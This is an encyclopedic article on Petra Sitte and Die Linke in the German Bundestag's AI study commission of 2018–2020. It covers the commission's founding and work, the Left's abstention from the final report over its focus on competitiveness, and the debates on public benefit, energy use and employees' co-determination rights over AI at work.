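# Petra Sitte and Die Linke in the German Bundestag's Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

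## Petra Sitte, the AI commission and the Left's abstention

Petra Sitte is a German politician of the Left (Die Linke), a democratic socialist party. She sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2005 to 2025 and worked mainly on science and digital policy. From September 2018 to autumn 2020 she was a full member of the Bundestag's study commission on artificial intelligence, a temporary body of members of parliament and outside experts. The commission was to examine what AI would mean for Germany and recommend what lawmakers should do about it. The Left helped to found the commission in 2018, but was the only parliamentary group to abstain when it adopted its final report in 2020. A parliamentary group, or Fraktion, consists of the members of one party, or of allied parties, who act together in the Bundestag.

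### Sitte's career

Sitte, born in Dresden in 1960, studied economics at the Martin Luther University of Halle-Wittenberg in East Germany. She graduated in 1983, stayed on as a researcher and assistant, and received her doctorate in 1987. In 1990, the year Germany reunified, she entered the state parliament of Saxony-Anhalt, where she served until she moved to the Bundestag in 2005.

In Berlin she joined the committee on the digital agenda and the committee on education, research and technology assessment, and became a deputy chair of her parliamentary group. She continued to work on both subjects after the AI commission finished. Minutes of the Deutscher Bundestag (2023) list her as a member of the Committee on Digital Affairs in November 2023, and a Deutscher Bundestag (2024) document names her as a rapporteur for the education and research committee in June 2024. She did not stand in the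 2025 election.

Her party had already taken part in a similar commission, on the internet and digital society, which the Bundestag set up in March 2010. It finished in April 2013 with the *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2013). According to FIfF-Kommunikation (2013), the journal of a German association of computer professionals, the Left raised ownership, socially fair access to the internet and the internet's democratic possibilities in every working group. Ownership here means control over networks, platforms and content, and the income from them. Fair access concerns people who stay offline because they can't afford a connection or can't get one where they live. The democratic question is whether the internet gives citizens more say or just offers them more to consume.

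Sitte raised these concerns about AI too. When the Bundestag debated the AI commission's report on 5 November 2020, she called for access to algorithms and for social and political control of AI systems (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht* [verbatim record], 2020).

### What a study commission can do

The German name, Enquete-Kommission, comes from the French word for an inquiry. In a leaflet in simplified German, the Deutscher Bundestag (2018) described it as a group of experts that investigates one subject, answers questions about it and advises on how to deal with it. It consists of members of parliament and outside specialists. It cannot pass laws or bind the government, so its recommendations take effect only if a ministry or a majority in the Bundestag acts on them.

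In the November 2020 debate, Hansjörg Durz of the Christian Democratic CDU/CSU group told the Bundestag that the governing parties were already acting on parts of the report. He named a reform of competition law and a planned clause to give researchers access to social network data. But both projects depended on the governing majority, which did not include the Left.

When the AI commission was founded, Daniela Kolbe of the Social Democrats (SPD), who went on to chair it, said she liked study commissions because they work from evidence, across party lines and towards a consensus. This expectation of consensus explains much of the irritation that the Left's abstention later caused.

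### The founding of the AI commission

The two governing groups, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, put forward the first plan. In a May 2018 paper published by the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the Bavarian members of the CDU/CSU group, they called AI a driver of innovation and a decisive factor in competition between companies. They wanted Germany to lead in innovation and announced a motion for a study commission on AI's opportunities and challenges.

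The motion had more backers by the time it reached the plenary on 28 June 2018. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), named the CDU/CSU, the SPD, the liberal FDP and the Left as joint founders. The commission's full title was now "Artificial Intelligence: Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential". An SPD press release still used a shorter version in September, which left out social and ecological potential.

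It is hard to tell how much the Left contributed to the wider mandate. Anna Christmann of the Greens, whose group supported the motion but was not among the joint founders, attributed the mandate's breadth to good talks across the groups, according to the verbatim record of the Deutscher Bundestag (2018). As a co-signatory, the Left can claim some of the credit, but hardly all of it. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) also welcomed the commission. Its speaker Marc Jongen complained that nobody had asked his group to sign; Tankred Schipanski of the CDU/CSU replied that all groups had received the offer.

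Sitte's speech that day best shows what she expected. She found the debate timely because machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, was producing systems whose decisions people could not easily follow. She acknowledged that the Bundestag might seem a little late, since the term "artificial intelligence" was sixty years old. She preferred "machine learning" as the more accurate term. She expected these systems to move into areas that had belonged to humans alone, including road traffic, communication between people and legal dealings.

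Sitte thought some of the questions needed quick answers. Her example was text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text and data, which machine learning requires. The European Union was then negotiating a copyright reform, and she warned the CDU/CSU that the reform's restrictions would affect AI. Other questions went well beyond everyday politics, above all how society should treat machines with properties comparable to human ones. She was glad that the founding motion covered this. She hoped the commission would manage to address everything from current technical conditions to the question of who dominates whom, and that its results would not be filed away and ignored.

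### Two years of work, mostly behind closed doors

The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, attending, as the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion reported in *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). It had 38 members, 19 from parliament and 19 from outside. The parliamentary groups nominated experts, and the SPD's four included Lothar Schröder, from the leadership of the trade union ver.di, and the roboticist Sami Haddadin. Professors, company founders and theologians also took part. The deputy chair, Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU, later said that 270 people had contributed directly or indirectly.

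Because the subject was so broad, the members divided the work among six project groups that ran in parallel:

- AI and the economy
- AI and the state
- AI and health
- AI and work, education and research
- AI and mobility
- AI and media

Each of the six project groups wrote its own part of the report, with its own recommendations. The economy group, for instance, described one future it wanted and one it wanted to avoid, then asked how to reach the first. An overarching part covered topics common to all six groups, such as data, discrimination, law, ethics and the environment. Schröder and Röspel (2020), who compiled extracts from the report for trade unionists, counted 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups. René Röspel led the SPD's members in the commission and chaired the project group on work.

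The public saw little of this. At the founding debate, Christmann objected to meetings behind closed doors, arguing that people could hardly trust a technology if parliament discussed its consequences without them. In the same sitting, Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU promised a debate with the public. Two years later, Sitte accused the majority of stalling on public participation for at least a year and a half and of involving the public only once there were results. She told the Bundestag that this must never happen to a study commission again.

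Green members and Mario Brandenburg of the FDP applauded her on this point. Brandenburg had himself just said that more participation would have been good, and that the commission had discussed high technology for two years and produced 800 pages of paper. Christmann thought the online consultation had come far too late. The complaint about procedure cannot by itself explain why only the Left withheld its approval, because the Greens and the FDP shared it and voted for the report.

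### What the report covered

The Bundestag published the report on 28 October 2020 as document 19/23700. It runs to about 800 pages. Sauer said the commission's jointly written part was 500 pages long, and Brandenburg spoke of more than 230 proposals.

The commission defined AI systems as intelligent systems of hardware or software, designed by humans, that process data to solve complex problems. It concentrated on learning systems, in which the initial configuration by a human is only a starting point and the system adjusts how it works through training on data. The commission noted that people often find the resulting behaviour hard to understand.

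The members then wrote, in a passage that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, that no existing system came anywhere near human abilities and that researchers disagreed about how close such systems could ever come. The commission considered such a development very unlikely in the short or medium term. It therefore confined itself to weak or narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, and only to those already in use or realistic within a few years. The members wrote this two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced much faster than they expected.

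The focus on narrow AI made the work manageable and suited a body that had to give lawmakers usable advice on hiring software, medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. It also left out much of what Sitte had hoped for in 2018. The founding motion included her question about machines with human-like properties, but the report had little room for it. She did not return to the question in her speech of November 2020. All her criticism there concerned who profits from the kinds of systems the commission had studied, who controls them, and what rules should apply to them.

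### The vote

Members who disagreed with a passage could attach a dissenting opinion (Sondervotum), which the Bundestag printed with the report. There were 71 of these and 6 replies to them. All sides dissented. The CDU/CSU wanted a more permissive data policy, the FDP objected to regulation in advance, the SPD asked for rules graded by risk, and the Greens asked for clear rules on social media. The AfD added several opinions. Sauer nevertheless held the Left and the AfD largely responsible for more than 90 pages of dissent.

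Hoffmann (2020) reported in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article for the weekly *Jungle World*, that almost all groups had approved the report as a whole and only the Left had abstained.

| Parliamentary group | Founding of the commission, 2018 | Final report, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Joint founder | Approved |
| SPD | Joint founder | Approved |
| FDP | Joint founder | Approved |
| The Left | Joint founder | Abstained |
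| Greens | Supported the motion | Approved |
| AfD | Welcomed the commission | Approved |

The AfD's position caused some confusion in the plenary. Sauer said that the commission had "lost" both the AfD and the Left, but Peter Felser of the AfD had stated earlier in the debate that his group had agreed to the report, which he called the lowest common denominator of all groups. Daniela Kluckert of the FDP said that the AfD had not written a line in the project group she had led.

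The parliamentary groups voted on the report in the commission. At the end of the plenary debate, Schäuble pointed out that there were no motions to decide, and the Bundestag took note of the report. The Left's abstention therefore did not affect the report's adoption or standing. It was a political statement, which Sitte justified mainly by citing the commission's focus on Germany's competitive position against the United States and China.

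Speakers from the CDU/CSU and the FDP criticised the abstention. Kluckert said the Left had refused a compromise that contained many of its own demands, though she did not say which, and accused it of using democratic customs without upholding them. Durz did not object to the Left's dissenting opinions, but he could not understand why a group that had been heavily involved in the negotiations, and had put its disagreements on record, still would not approve the result. Two Left members, Jan Korte and Jessica Tatti, heckled in response, with Tatti calling out to Sauer, "We are not obliged to agree with you on everything."

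Durz's objection is the more serious of the two, since dissenting opinions are meant to let a group support a report while disagreeing with parts of it, and all the other groups used them that way. But Sitte's main complaint was about the aim the majority had given AI policy in general, which a dissenting opinion on a single chapter would not have addressed. Marc Biadacz of the CDU/CSU would have preferred a plain yes or no from the Left. Sitte's speech suggests a position in between, since she called AI an epochal technology and considered the commission justified, but regretted how it had used its opportunity.

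## Public benefit or national competitiveness as the aim of AI policy

Sitte accused the commission's majority of *Standortlogik* (literally "location logic", roughly "competitiveness focus"), the habit of treating a country mainly as a place to do business. She wanted politicians to judge AI by what it did for the general public.

### Sitte's argument

In a press statement that Hoffmann quotes, Sitte criticized the lack of proposals for basing AI development on a different European concept of social and democratic values. She wrote that the commission had instead defined domestic development only in terms of competition with the United States and China. "We consider the focus on pure competitiveness wrong," she concluded.

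She gave her reasons in the plenary debate, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's record. She began by saying that people program and use AI systems, and that people make mistakes and pursue interests. If the algorithm is faulty or the data one-sided, she said, the results are dubious even though the machine has followed its instructions exactly.

Die Linke had wanted a balance between the public good and economic interests. Sitte said that nobody in the commission denied that AI would change society, but that her group had to press repeatedly for attention to the public good. In the end the majorities favoured a focus on competitiveness because AI was a market worth billions. She expected this to deepen conflicts that were older than digitalisation. Later in the speech she spoke of unequal power, unequal wealth and social division, both within and between countries.

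She also doubted that the race could be won. There might be the odd AI application "made in Germany", but individual products could not compete with the concentration of power in the data economy. She rejected both the Chinese and the American models. In China, she said, the state used AI to collect data on an unprecedented scale for total political surveillance, while in the United States companies did the same for profit and to monitor their employees. She wanted Europe to take its own path, through cooperation between countries and regulation of an opaque platform market that a few companies dominate.

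These two arguments are separate, because a reader can accept that Germany will not beat the American platforms with single products and still want Europe to try with larger ones. Only the first argument, about the public good, is an objection to competitiveness as an aim.

The commission had a concept of European values, though a general one, so the word "only" in the press statement goes too far. Marc Jongen of the AfD read out a passage of the final report in which the members asked that AI applications serve people's well-being and dignity first and benefit society. Hoffmann quotes a summary of the report that calls for democratic control of AI, based on an agreement about a good and just life for present and future generations.

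Sitte's complaint applies better to how some of the majority's speakers justified those values. Daniela Kolbe, the SPD chair, said that useful and trustworthy AI could become a "unique selling point". Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU hoped that "AI made in Europe" would set the continent apart. On this view, ethics and competitiveness support each other because customers prefer products they can trust. This argument may often hold, but it is weak where a socially useful system earns nothing or a harmful one earns a great deal, which are the cases the Left worried about.

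### The dispute over the government's 2018 strategy

The argument was two years old by then. The federal government had published its AI strategy on 15 November 2018, with three billion euros for the period up to 2025. On 12 December the Bundestag's research committee discussed AI policy, including motions from the AfD, the FDP and the Greens. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2019), the committee's report on that meeting, attributes statements to parliamentary groups, so the Left's position cannot be attributed to Sitte personally, although she was the group's rapporteur and may well have spoken for it.

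The Left thought the strategy lacked a common thread and disagreed with its basic direction. It argued that every country with an AI strategy wanted to lead the field and had chosen much the same priorities. Because the problems AI was supposed to help with were mostly global, the party thought it made more sense for countries to work together.

The group drew a practical example from a committee trip to France, where members had heard from Cédric Villani, the French member of parliament chiefly responsible for his country's AI strategy. Villani thought that German AI research had some catching up to do but that Germans were good at turning research into applications, and that the reverse was true of France. The Left saw a need for much closer coordination between the two countries. Villani's diagnosis differed from the usual one in Berlin. The German government told the same meeting that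 Germany was relatively strong in basic research and that application could still improve.

The CDU/CSU defended the strategy in terms that Sitte later objected to. It wanted good research, innovation and value creation for a successful *Wirtschaftsstandort*, or business location. It also preferred to connect German research centres with one another and build on national strengths before turning to Germany's European neighbours. The SPD took a position between those of the CDU/CSU and Sitte. It supported the strategy but rejected both China's social credit system and what it saw as the purely economic orientation of the United States.

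The Left voted for the Greens' motion. In a draft of it, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (2018) rejected a "blind race" with the United States or China and called for an independent European path that took account of social justice and basic rights. They saw a consistent legal framework as a precondition for AI rather than an obstacle to it. The Left expressly supported the motion's focus on sustainability and the public good, because it did not expect companies to provide either.

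But the Greens also warned that Germany was losing touch with international developments, and their motion sought to make European technology more competitive. The Left could evidently accept competitiveness as one aim among several. It did not support the motion in every committee, however. It voted against the motion in the committee on internal affairs, together with the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD, and abstained in the defence committee. The committee report gives no reasons for either vote.

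### Whom the research ministry listened to

A ministry that hears mainly from companies may come to see AI much as companies do. In 2019 Sitte and other members of her parliamentary group asked the government, in a written question it was required to answer, who had influenced the research ministry as it put the AI strategy into practice. They had reason to ask because the government had already used the consultancy Roland Berger when it drew up the strategy.

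The members did not object to such contacts. They said it was important for the government to know the views and interests present in society, but wanted different positions to get an equal hearing. They also expected the government to disclose, unprompted, which outside demands it had included in its plans. So they asked for every submission the ministry had received, every agreed meeting, and any outside wording that officials had adopted.

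The Bundesregierung's answer, *Einflussnahme von Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertretern auf die Umsetzung der KI-Strategie* (2019), gave them only part of this. The government had not kept a complete record of contacts, which it considered neither legally necessary nor practicable, and it could not reconstruct which position papers it had received. It said that the ministry had awarded no additional contracts to outsiders to implement the strategy, and that officials had worked out the details of the measures without external participation.

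It did list eight contacts of the ministry's leadership between January and July 2019. They included a telephone call with the engineering company Bosch and meetings with the digital industry association Bitkom and the metalworkers' union IG Metall. Most of the others were with research and public bodies. A second list covered 16 events on AI that ministers or senior officials had attended since May 2018. At least six were visits to companies or events held by business organisations, among them the Federation of German Industries and the CDU's economic council. No trade union, consumer group or environmental organisation is listed as a host.

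The lists lean towards business and research. They show access but not influence, and the government warned that both lists might be incomplete. Perhaps the most telling detail is the government's description of the leadership's conversations as dealing with the needs of business, science and society, and with "prospects for Germany as a location". The government denied that lobbyists had written its measures, but it readily used the language of competitiveness.

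### Public money, open source and shared data

The commission's project group on the economy disagreed about what the state should fund, according to a summary of its provisional results that the Deutscher Bundestag published in December 2019. Most members wanted the state to invest more heavily in start-ups, applied research, AI infrastructure and the transfer of research to medium-sized companies. According to a footnote, a minority believed that AI as such did not deserve public funding and wanted to fund only the development and use of AI that promotes the public good.

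The footnote does not name the minority. The Left probably belonged to it, because the position follows from what The Left had told the research committee a year earlier, and Sitte later said that conflict had been especially sharp in the project groups on work and on the economy. The Left's representatives in the economy group were Jessica Tatti and the outside expert Florian Butollo. But other members could have held the same view. The Greens had asked the government to align support for innovation with sustainability and the public good. Röspel (2019), of the SPD, wrote in *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* that social progress had to follow technological progress. Sitte herself asked in the plenary for a "balance" with economic interests, which is milder than a rule excluding everything else.

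Such a rule would be easy to apply to a finished product, such as software that reads medical scans, but harder to apply to research, because a better training method can serve a hospital and an advertising company equally well. The members of the economy group disagreed about whether AI is a neutral "empty shell" that takes its value from its use.

Someone must also decide what the public good is. Jongen asked who could possibly be against a benefit to society, then pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party justified its social credit system in similar terms. His question was reasonable, though his comparison with German pandemic policy was far-fetched. The Left's answer would have to concern how the public good is decided. In 2018 it had asked for the commission to meet in public and for civil society to take part.

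The majority made a smaller concession to the same idea by proposing "moonshot projects", ambitious undertakings that society considers desirable. It wanted the public to suggest projects, which would have received support alongside ordinary business funding.

Open source was another way of tying AI to public benefit. Publishing software code so that others can inspect, use and change it would give outsiders some of the access to algorithms that Sitte demanded and make public bodies less dependent on a single supplier. In December 2018, The Left voted for the Greens' motion, which called for promoting both open source and open data.

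The demand has since become harder to meet. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Generative KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a paper on the use of text- and image-producing AI in public administration, describes open-source generative AI as an increasingly illusory alternative. One difficulty is that such a model's behaviour cannot be read from its code. A company can release the finished model for download but keep the training data secret, so outsiders can run the model but cannot trace how it came to behave as it does. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that supports Wikipedia, nevertheless shares the concern behind the demand, warning that authorities are becoming dependent on a few providers, who may soon charge several times today's prices.

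The groups were closer on data than the tone of the debate suggests. The Left supported open data, which anyone may use, and asked in committee why the government wanted a new platform when it could develop GovData, the existing national portal. The government replied that a federal and state planning council had proposed a common exchange standard, and referred the details to the interior ministry. The economy project group also wanted to open up closed data. It suggested data cooperatives and discussed independent trustees to manage shared data. It also considered requiring companies with public contracts to pass on data if they provided essential services or had privileged access to the data.

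Schön wanted to replace the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible with one of handling it carefully. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD objected that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not data, and criticised dissenting opinions that would have removed two of its principles. Members of Die Linke applauded her.

### Energy and growth

Most speakers in November 2020 described AI as good for the environment. Anna Christmann of the Greens, whose group had pushed for a separate chapter on climate protection, said that AI could make wind power more productive and that connected transport could reduce emissions. René Röspel expected more efficient use of energy and raw materials, but warned that the opposite could happen if politicians did not regulate.

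Sitte wanted AI to contribute to a social and ecological transformation of the economy, and its developers to treat climate change as a challenge to civilisation. She thought the commission had done less than was necessary and less than it could have. She blamed an "unchecked ideology of growth", which she said would widen existing inequalities if nobody considered the social setting in which AI operates.

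She did not mention AI's own electricity use. Christmann did, calling AI "hungry for energy" and asking for efficient data centres that run on green power. A year earlier, the economy project group had noted the high energy use of current and future applications, found further developments hard to predict, and recommended that the government plan AI and energy policy together. It also wanted support for energy-efficient systems and a "Sustainable AI" brand with concrete requirements.

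The majority also considered AI's environmental footprint, but the two sides differed on what they expected efficiency to achieve. If AI lowers the energy needed for each delivery, a logistics company can use less energy or make more deliveries. A brand for efficient AI does nothing to limit the number of deliveries. Sitte's criticism of growth addressed this problem, but she named no measure that would limit growth, whereas the project group's recommendations were specific enough for a ministry to act on.

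Her group took up the subject again in a 2023 motion on the planned EU rules for AI, with Sitte as first signatory. In the motion's title, the group demanded that AI regulation be sustainable and socially just (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht*, 2023). Wikimedia Deutschland has since raised the more basic question of whether an authority needs generative AI for a given task at all. It says that older technologies are better and less damaging for comparing data sets automatically, for example, and warns that generative AI could cause Germany to miss several sustainability goals at once.

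### The case for competitiveness

The best argument against Sitte came from the Greens, who shared many of her aims. Danyal Bayaz told the Bundestag that complaining about China and having the best ethics were not enough. Only those who build technology themselves, he argued, can set standards that others follow or even have to follow. To be a champion in the ethics of AI, Germany also had to be a champion in its application. Members of the Left applauded this too. Christmann made the same point about people, saying that without the experts who develop AI, Europe would be left on the spectators' bench.

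The economy project group had reached this conclusion in 2019. It thought a pioneer in ethics was unlikely to succeed without technical ability, robust infrastructure and business models that could grow. The members found that Europe was too slow to scale up pilot projects and lacked control over computing power, cloud services and shared data. They too wanted an independent European path, but one that could compete with the United States and China.

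They also thought Germany was spending too little. They compared its three billion euros with the 12.8 billion that a single Chinese city planned to spend and up to 16 billion from the Chinese company Alibaba. In December 2018, the government had put American state spending at ten billion euros over five years, three quarters of it military, and Chinese spending at five billion up to 2030. It argued that Germany was doing no less relative to the size of its economy. The two comparisons count different things, and the Chinese city's figure is for planned spending. Even by the government's lower figures, Germany had the smallest budget of the three countries.

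Mario Brandenburg of the FDP was more worried about rules that came too early. He said Germany was behind in many areas and was acting like the last runner in a race who demands a speed limit for the others. He added that citizens could form their own judgement of AI only by using it, and that they had had too little contact with it to do so. His colleague Daniela Kluckert wanted every ministry to choose ten AI applications, put them out to tender and introduce them, so that the state would create demand. She saw innovation and prosperity as social aims in themselves because they gave later generations the chance to advance.

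Others denied that there was a conflict. Falko Mohrs of the SPD said the actual purpose of progress was to benefit society. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU worried, as Sitte did, about the power of large technology companies. He wanted fairer competition and wider access to data, so that many small companies could use AI, not just a few big ones.

Bayaz also objected to placing Europe at an equal distance from China and the United States. He did not name Sitte, but her two parallel descriptions were open to this criticism. He argued that Europe and the United States shared democracy and human rights and should develop AI together, for instance to fight cancer. Sitte's comparison was about data collection, and on that point it had some merit, but it left out that Americans can vote their government out and take companies to court.

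The GDPR weakens the claim that only leaders in technology can set the rules. The EU passed it without having companies to match Google or Facebook, and, as Korkmaz-Emre pointed out in the same debate, it had won recognition around the world. A large market gives lawmakers power over anyone who wants to sell there. They can use that power to forbid or restrict a product, but not to make a foreign company develop what Europeans need or keep supplying it at an affordable price. For that, Europe needs its own researchers, computers, and companies or public institutions. The Left's cooperative path would have needed them too, and Sitte did not say in her speech who would build and run them.

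Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, praised the commission's final report as a unique overview and a lasting work of reference (Bitkom, 2020). He called AI one of the decisive technologies of the future, if not the decisive one.

The CDU/CSU, in opposition from 2021, later returned to the theme with a motion to strengthen AI "as a key technology for Germany's future". The research committee held a public hearing on the motion on 15 May 2024, for which the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll* (2024) lists Sitte as the Left's rapporteur. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung* (2024) records that the Left voted against the motion four weeks later, along with the three governing parties (the SPD, the Greens and the FDP) and the BSW, which had split from the Left. The AfD abstained. Because the whole governing coalition also opposed the motion, the vote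 alone is weak evidence of the Left's view of competitiveness.

The government's advisers still pursue competitiveness, which an expert commission at the economics ministry put in the title of its final report, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, 2026). The first of the commission's *Prinzipien* is that Germany should build a sovereign AI infrastructure of data centres and cloud technology step by step, according to actual demand, and offer it at attractive prices. After Sitte's departure, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues continued the Left's opposition in the Bundestag with *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026). According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2026), they argued that AI was no cure-all and that its use carried great risks for society, to which the federal administration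 had to pay particular attention.

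## AI at work and the rights of employees

AI policy starts to affect most employees when their employer buys software that draws up the roster or sorts job applications. AI at work was one of the subjects on which Sitte had found conflict in the commission especially sharp. Yet Lothar Schröder, the ver.di trade unionist who sat in the project groups on work and on the economy, thought the commission had met most of his union's demands.

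According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), Jessica Tatti represented the Left in the project group on work, with Florian Butollo as her substitute. Sitte sat in the groups on health and media instead of the one on work. Tatti had one of the work group's 13 seats. The CDU/CSU had five and the SPD three, including Schröder's and Röspel's. The AfD had two, and the FDP and the Greens had one each.

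### What a works council can do

In German companies with at least five employees, the staff may elect a works council to represent them. Co-determination (Mitbestimmung) is their legal right to take part in certain company decisions, mainly through this council. The employer only has to inform or consult the council on some matters, but needs its consent on others. If the two sides cannot agree on a matter that requires consent, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

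Suppose a parcel company wants software that forecasts deliveries and allocates shifts, partly by recording how fast each employee works. Under the Works Constitution Act, the works council has a say in when the working day begins and ends, and in introducing and using technology that monitors behaviour or performance. So it can insist on an agreement before the company starts using the software. The agreement might settle which data the software uses, who sees individual figures and how an employee can contest a shift. The council can then check whether the company keeps to it.

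These rights have limits. As the majority explained in passages that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, the company and the works council can negotiate only within what data protection law allows. The council cannot sign away employees' legal protections, forbid the company to use AI, or decide how many people the company employs. If the software forecast only parcel volumes and recorded nothing about individuals, the council could no longer rely on its rights over monitoring, even if the forecasts led to heavier workloads.

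The majority saw further gaps. Works councils must protect employees' free development as individuals, but have no effective right to initiate measures for that purpose. They also do not represent self-employed people who work through digital platforms. After hearing testimony from a works council member at Amazon in Germany, the commission members concluded that a local council had far less power over AI than a global company. European works councils, which represent staff across borders, had only a right to be heard. Employees who have not elected a works council have none of these collective rights.

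### What the majority recommended

The majority's main criticism was that co-determination dated from a time when companies installed a machine and left it unchanged for years. A learning system changes while people use it. The members therefore wanted employees and works councils to help shape AI from the moment a company defines the system's purpose through configuration, operation, evaluation and further development. This would apply whether or not the system used personal data, closing the gap in the parcel example. They also wanted works councils to influence the amount and intensity of work that results from AI.

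Works councils can make little use of such rights if they do not understand the software. The majority asked for easy access to outside experts, paid for by the employer or the state, and suggested expanding publicly funded advice centres. It also wanted works councils to have a right of co-determination and initiative on further training, so that they could propose courses themselves.

For recruitment and other personnel matters, the work group set firmer limits. In a summary of the majority's position that the Bundestag published in September 2020, the members asked that humans continue to make the decisions. They said employers should tell the people affected that they use AI, for what purpose and by what logic. Employers should also not feed it data that people cannot consciously control, which would seem to rule out scoring applicants by involuntary facial expressions. In a survey that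 the commission cited, 53 percent of working people would let a computer decide on its own when checking spelling, but only 6 percent would when preselecting job applicants.

The majority was more cautious about new legislation on employee data. It noted that data protection commissioners and trade unions had been asking for specific, precise rules since 1984, and that AI could make the demand more important. But the work group recommended examples of good practice, technical standards and support for a labour ministry index of data protection in companies. The health group, to which Sitte belonged, wrote more directly that Germany needed up-to-date data protection for employees, with AI in nursing care in mind.

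The majority wanted a review of whether suitable criteria could be found for classifying vulnerable platform workers under social insurance law. The work group had no time to explore the wider future of social insurance and proposed an expert commission on the subject for the next parliamentary term.

### Schröder's scorecard

After the commission finished, Schröder compared its report with 21 of ver.di's demands. He rated 15 as met, four as partly met and two as unmet. One of the 15 concerns autonomous weapons and has little to do with employment.

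Schröder gave no reasons for individual marks. The table lists the six demands he did not consider fully met, with the closest passages from the extracts he and Röspel compiled.

| ver.di's demand | Schröder's mark | Closest passage from the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute work fairly | Partly met | Shorter working hours and extra days off in a vision for 2030 |
| Strengthen social insurance, with contributions from platform operators | Partly met | A review of criteria for classifying platform workers |
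| A legal right to lifelong training | Partly met | A say for works councils in training |
| A special data protection law for employees | Partly met | Standards, good examples and an index |
| State-funded part-time training leave | Unmet | None |
| Encourage and protect whistleblowers | Unmet | Whistleblowing named as a task for employees, without a plan to protect them |

Schröder was judging a report he had helped to write. He and Röspel also compiled their extracts for trade unionists to quote to lawmakers, which gave him a reason to emphasise agreement.

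Some of Schröder's marks are generous. He marked as met the demand that AI create more jobs than it destroys. The commission's members described this outcome in their vision for 2030 but could not guarantee it. They also wrote that there was little research on AI's effects on employment, and doubted whether earlier waves of automation were a reliable guide, since AI might replace kinds of mental work that earlier machines had not. Schröder also marked as met the demand that everyone benefit from AI's profits, although the members disagreed about a levy on companies' value added that could have helped pay for social insurance. The score of 15 therefore reflects wide agreement on aims but less agreement on legislation and funding.

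The SPD's role helps to explain that agreement, since on work, unlike on competitiveness, the Left had an ally inside the governing majority. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), Röspel called work his group's central subject in the commission and named co-determination, transparency and training as its instruments.

### What the Left wanted beyond this

The Left's demands partly overlapped with ver.di's. In 2023 it introduced two motions on co-determination, with Susanne Ferschl as first signatory. According to their titles, economic transformation needs strong co-determination, and co-determination needs works councils. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, a written opinion for the Bundestag's labour committee, Quinto (2023) names Sitte among the motions' signatories.

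Schröder had marked the demands for early involvement of employees and support for works councils as met, and the majority's proposals on both were substantial. But his list did not include a general right of consent to AI, so it cannot show whether the two sides differed only in emphasis on co-determination or also in how much power they wanted works councils to have. The second motion also addressed the problem that many companies have no works council, which better rights for existing councils cannot solve.

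Some demands in the Left's motion on the planned EU rules for AI also affect employees. In *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren*, Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2023) asked for a right to human review of decisions made wholly or partly by AI that seriously affect someone. The person would also be entitled to an understandable explanation, to see the personal data behind the decision, and to learn under what circumstances it would have been more favourable. For example, a rejected applicant might find out that a gap in their CV had lowered their ranking.

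Schröder had marked transparency and human responsibility as met, and the majority wanted humans to decide on personnel matters, so the disagreement here was narrower. The majority had mainly described how employers should behave, whereas the Left wanted to give each affected person a claim against the employer. Applicants particularly need such a claim, because a works council has little reason to contest the rejection of someone who does not work there.

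The motion also called for a complete ban on AI that claims to recognise emotions. ver.di's list had no such item, but the majority objected to the use of data beyond a person's control, which would have excluded much of this technology from personnel management. The majority and the Left were close on its use at work, but the Left wanted the ban to apply everywhere.

Sitte and her colleagues hardly differed from the commission on training. They wanted courses for public employees on what AI can do, its limits, and its risks to society and the climate. The commission's project group on the state had already recommended teaching as many administrative staff as possible how AI works and how it can discriminate. Neither proposal included the paid training leave that ver.di wanted, and the motion also did not mention whistleblowers.

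The clearer conflicts concerned money and binding law. A levy on value added would have taken money from companies, and contributions from platform operators would have raised the operators' costs. The majority recorded the dispute over the levy without naming the sides, so it cannot simply be described as the Left against everyone else.

### Does consent slow companies down?

The work group listed co-determination as both a strength and a risk for Germany, writing that the right to a say in introducing AI could delay progress and innovation in companies. A company with dozens of AI tools might have to negotiate an agreement for each. The majority's own proposals could make this worse, because a works council with a say in a system's further development might have to consider every major update.

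To limit the delay, the members suggested a framework agreement that settles common questions once, such as data protection and who may see the results. Shorter agreements would cover individual applications. They also recommended trials and joint laboratories before a company introduces a system. A framework agreement seems sensible for large companies, which have the staff to negotiate it and enough applications to make it worthwhile.

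The argument in principle for involving employees is that they are more willing to accept systems they helped to shape. The government had said so in its 2018 AI strategy, and the commission's majority agreed. In a 2019 ver.di survey cited by the commission, only 9 percent of works councils and similar bodies reported full involvement in planning AI, and another 23 percent reported partial involvement. About 88 percent wanted more and stronger rights at the planning stage. But these respondents had an interest in gaining more power, and the survey did not test whether companies that involved them introduced AI faster or more successfully.

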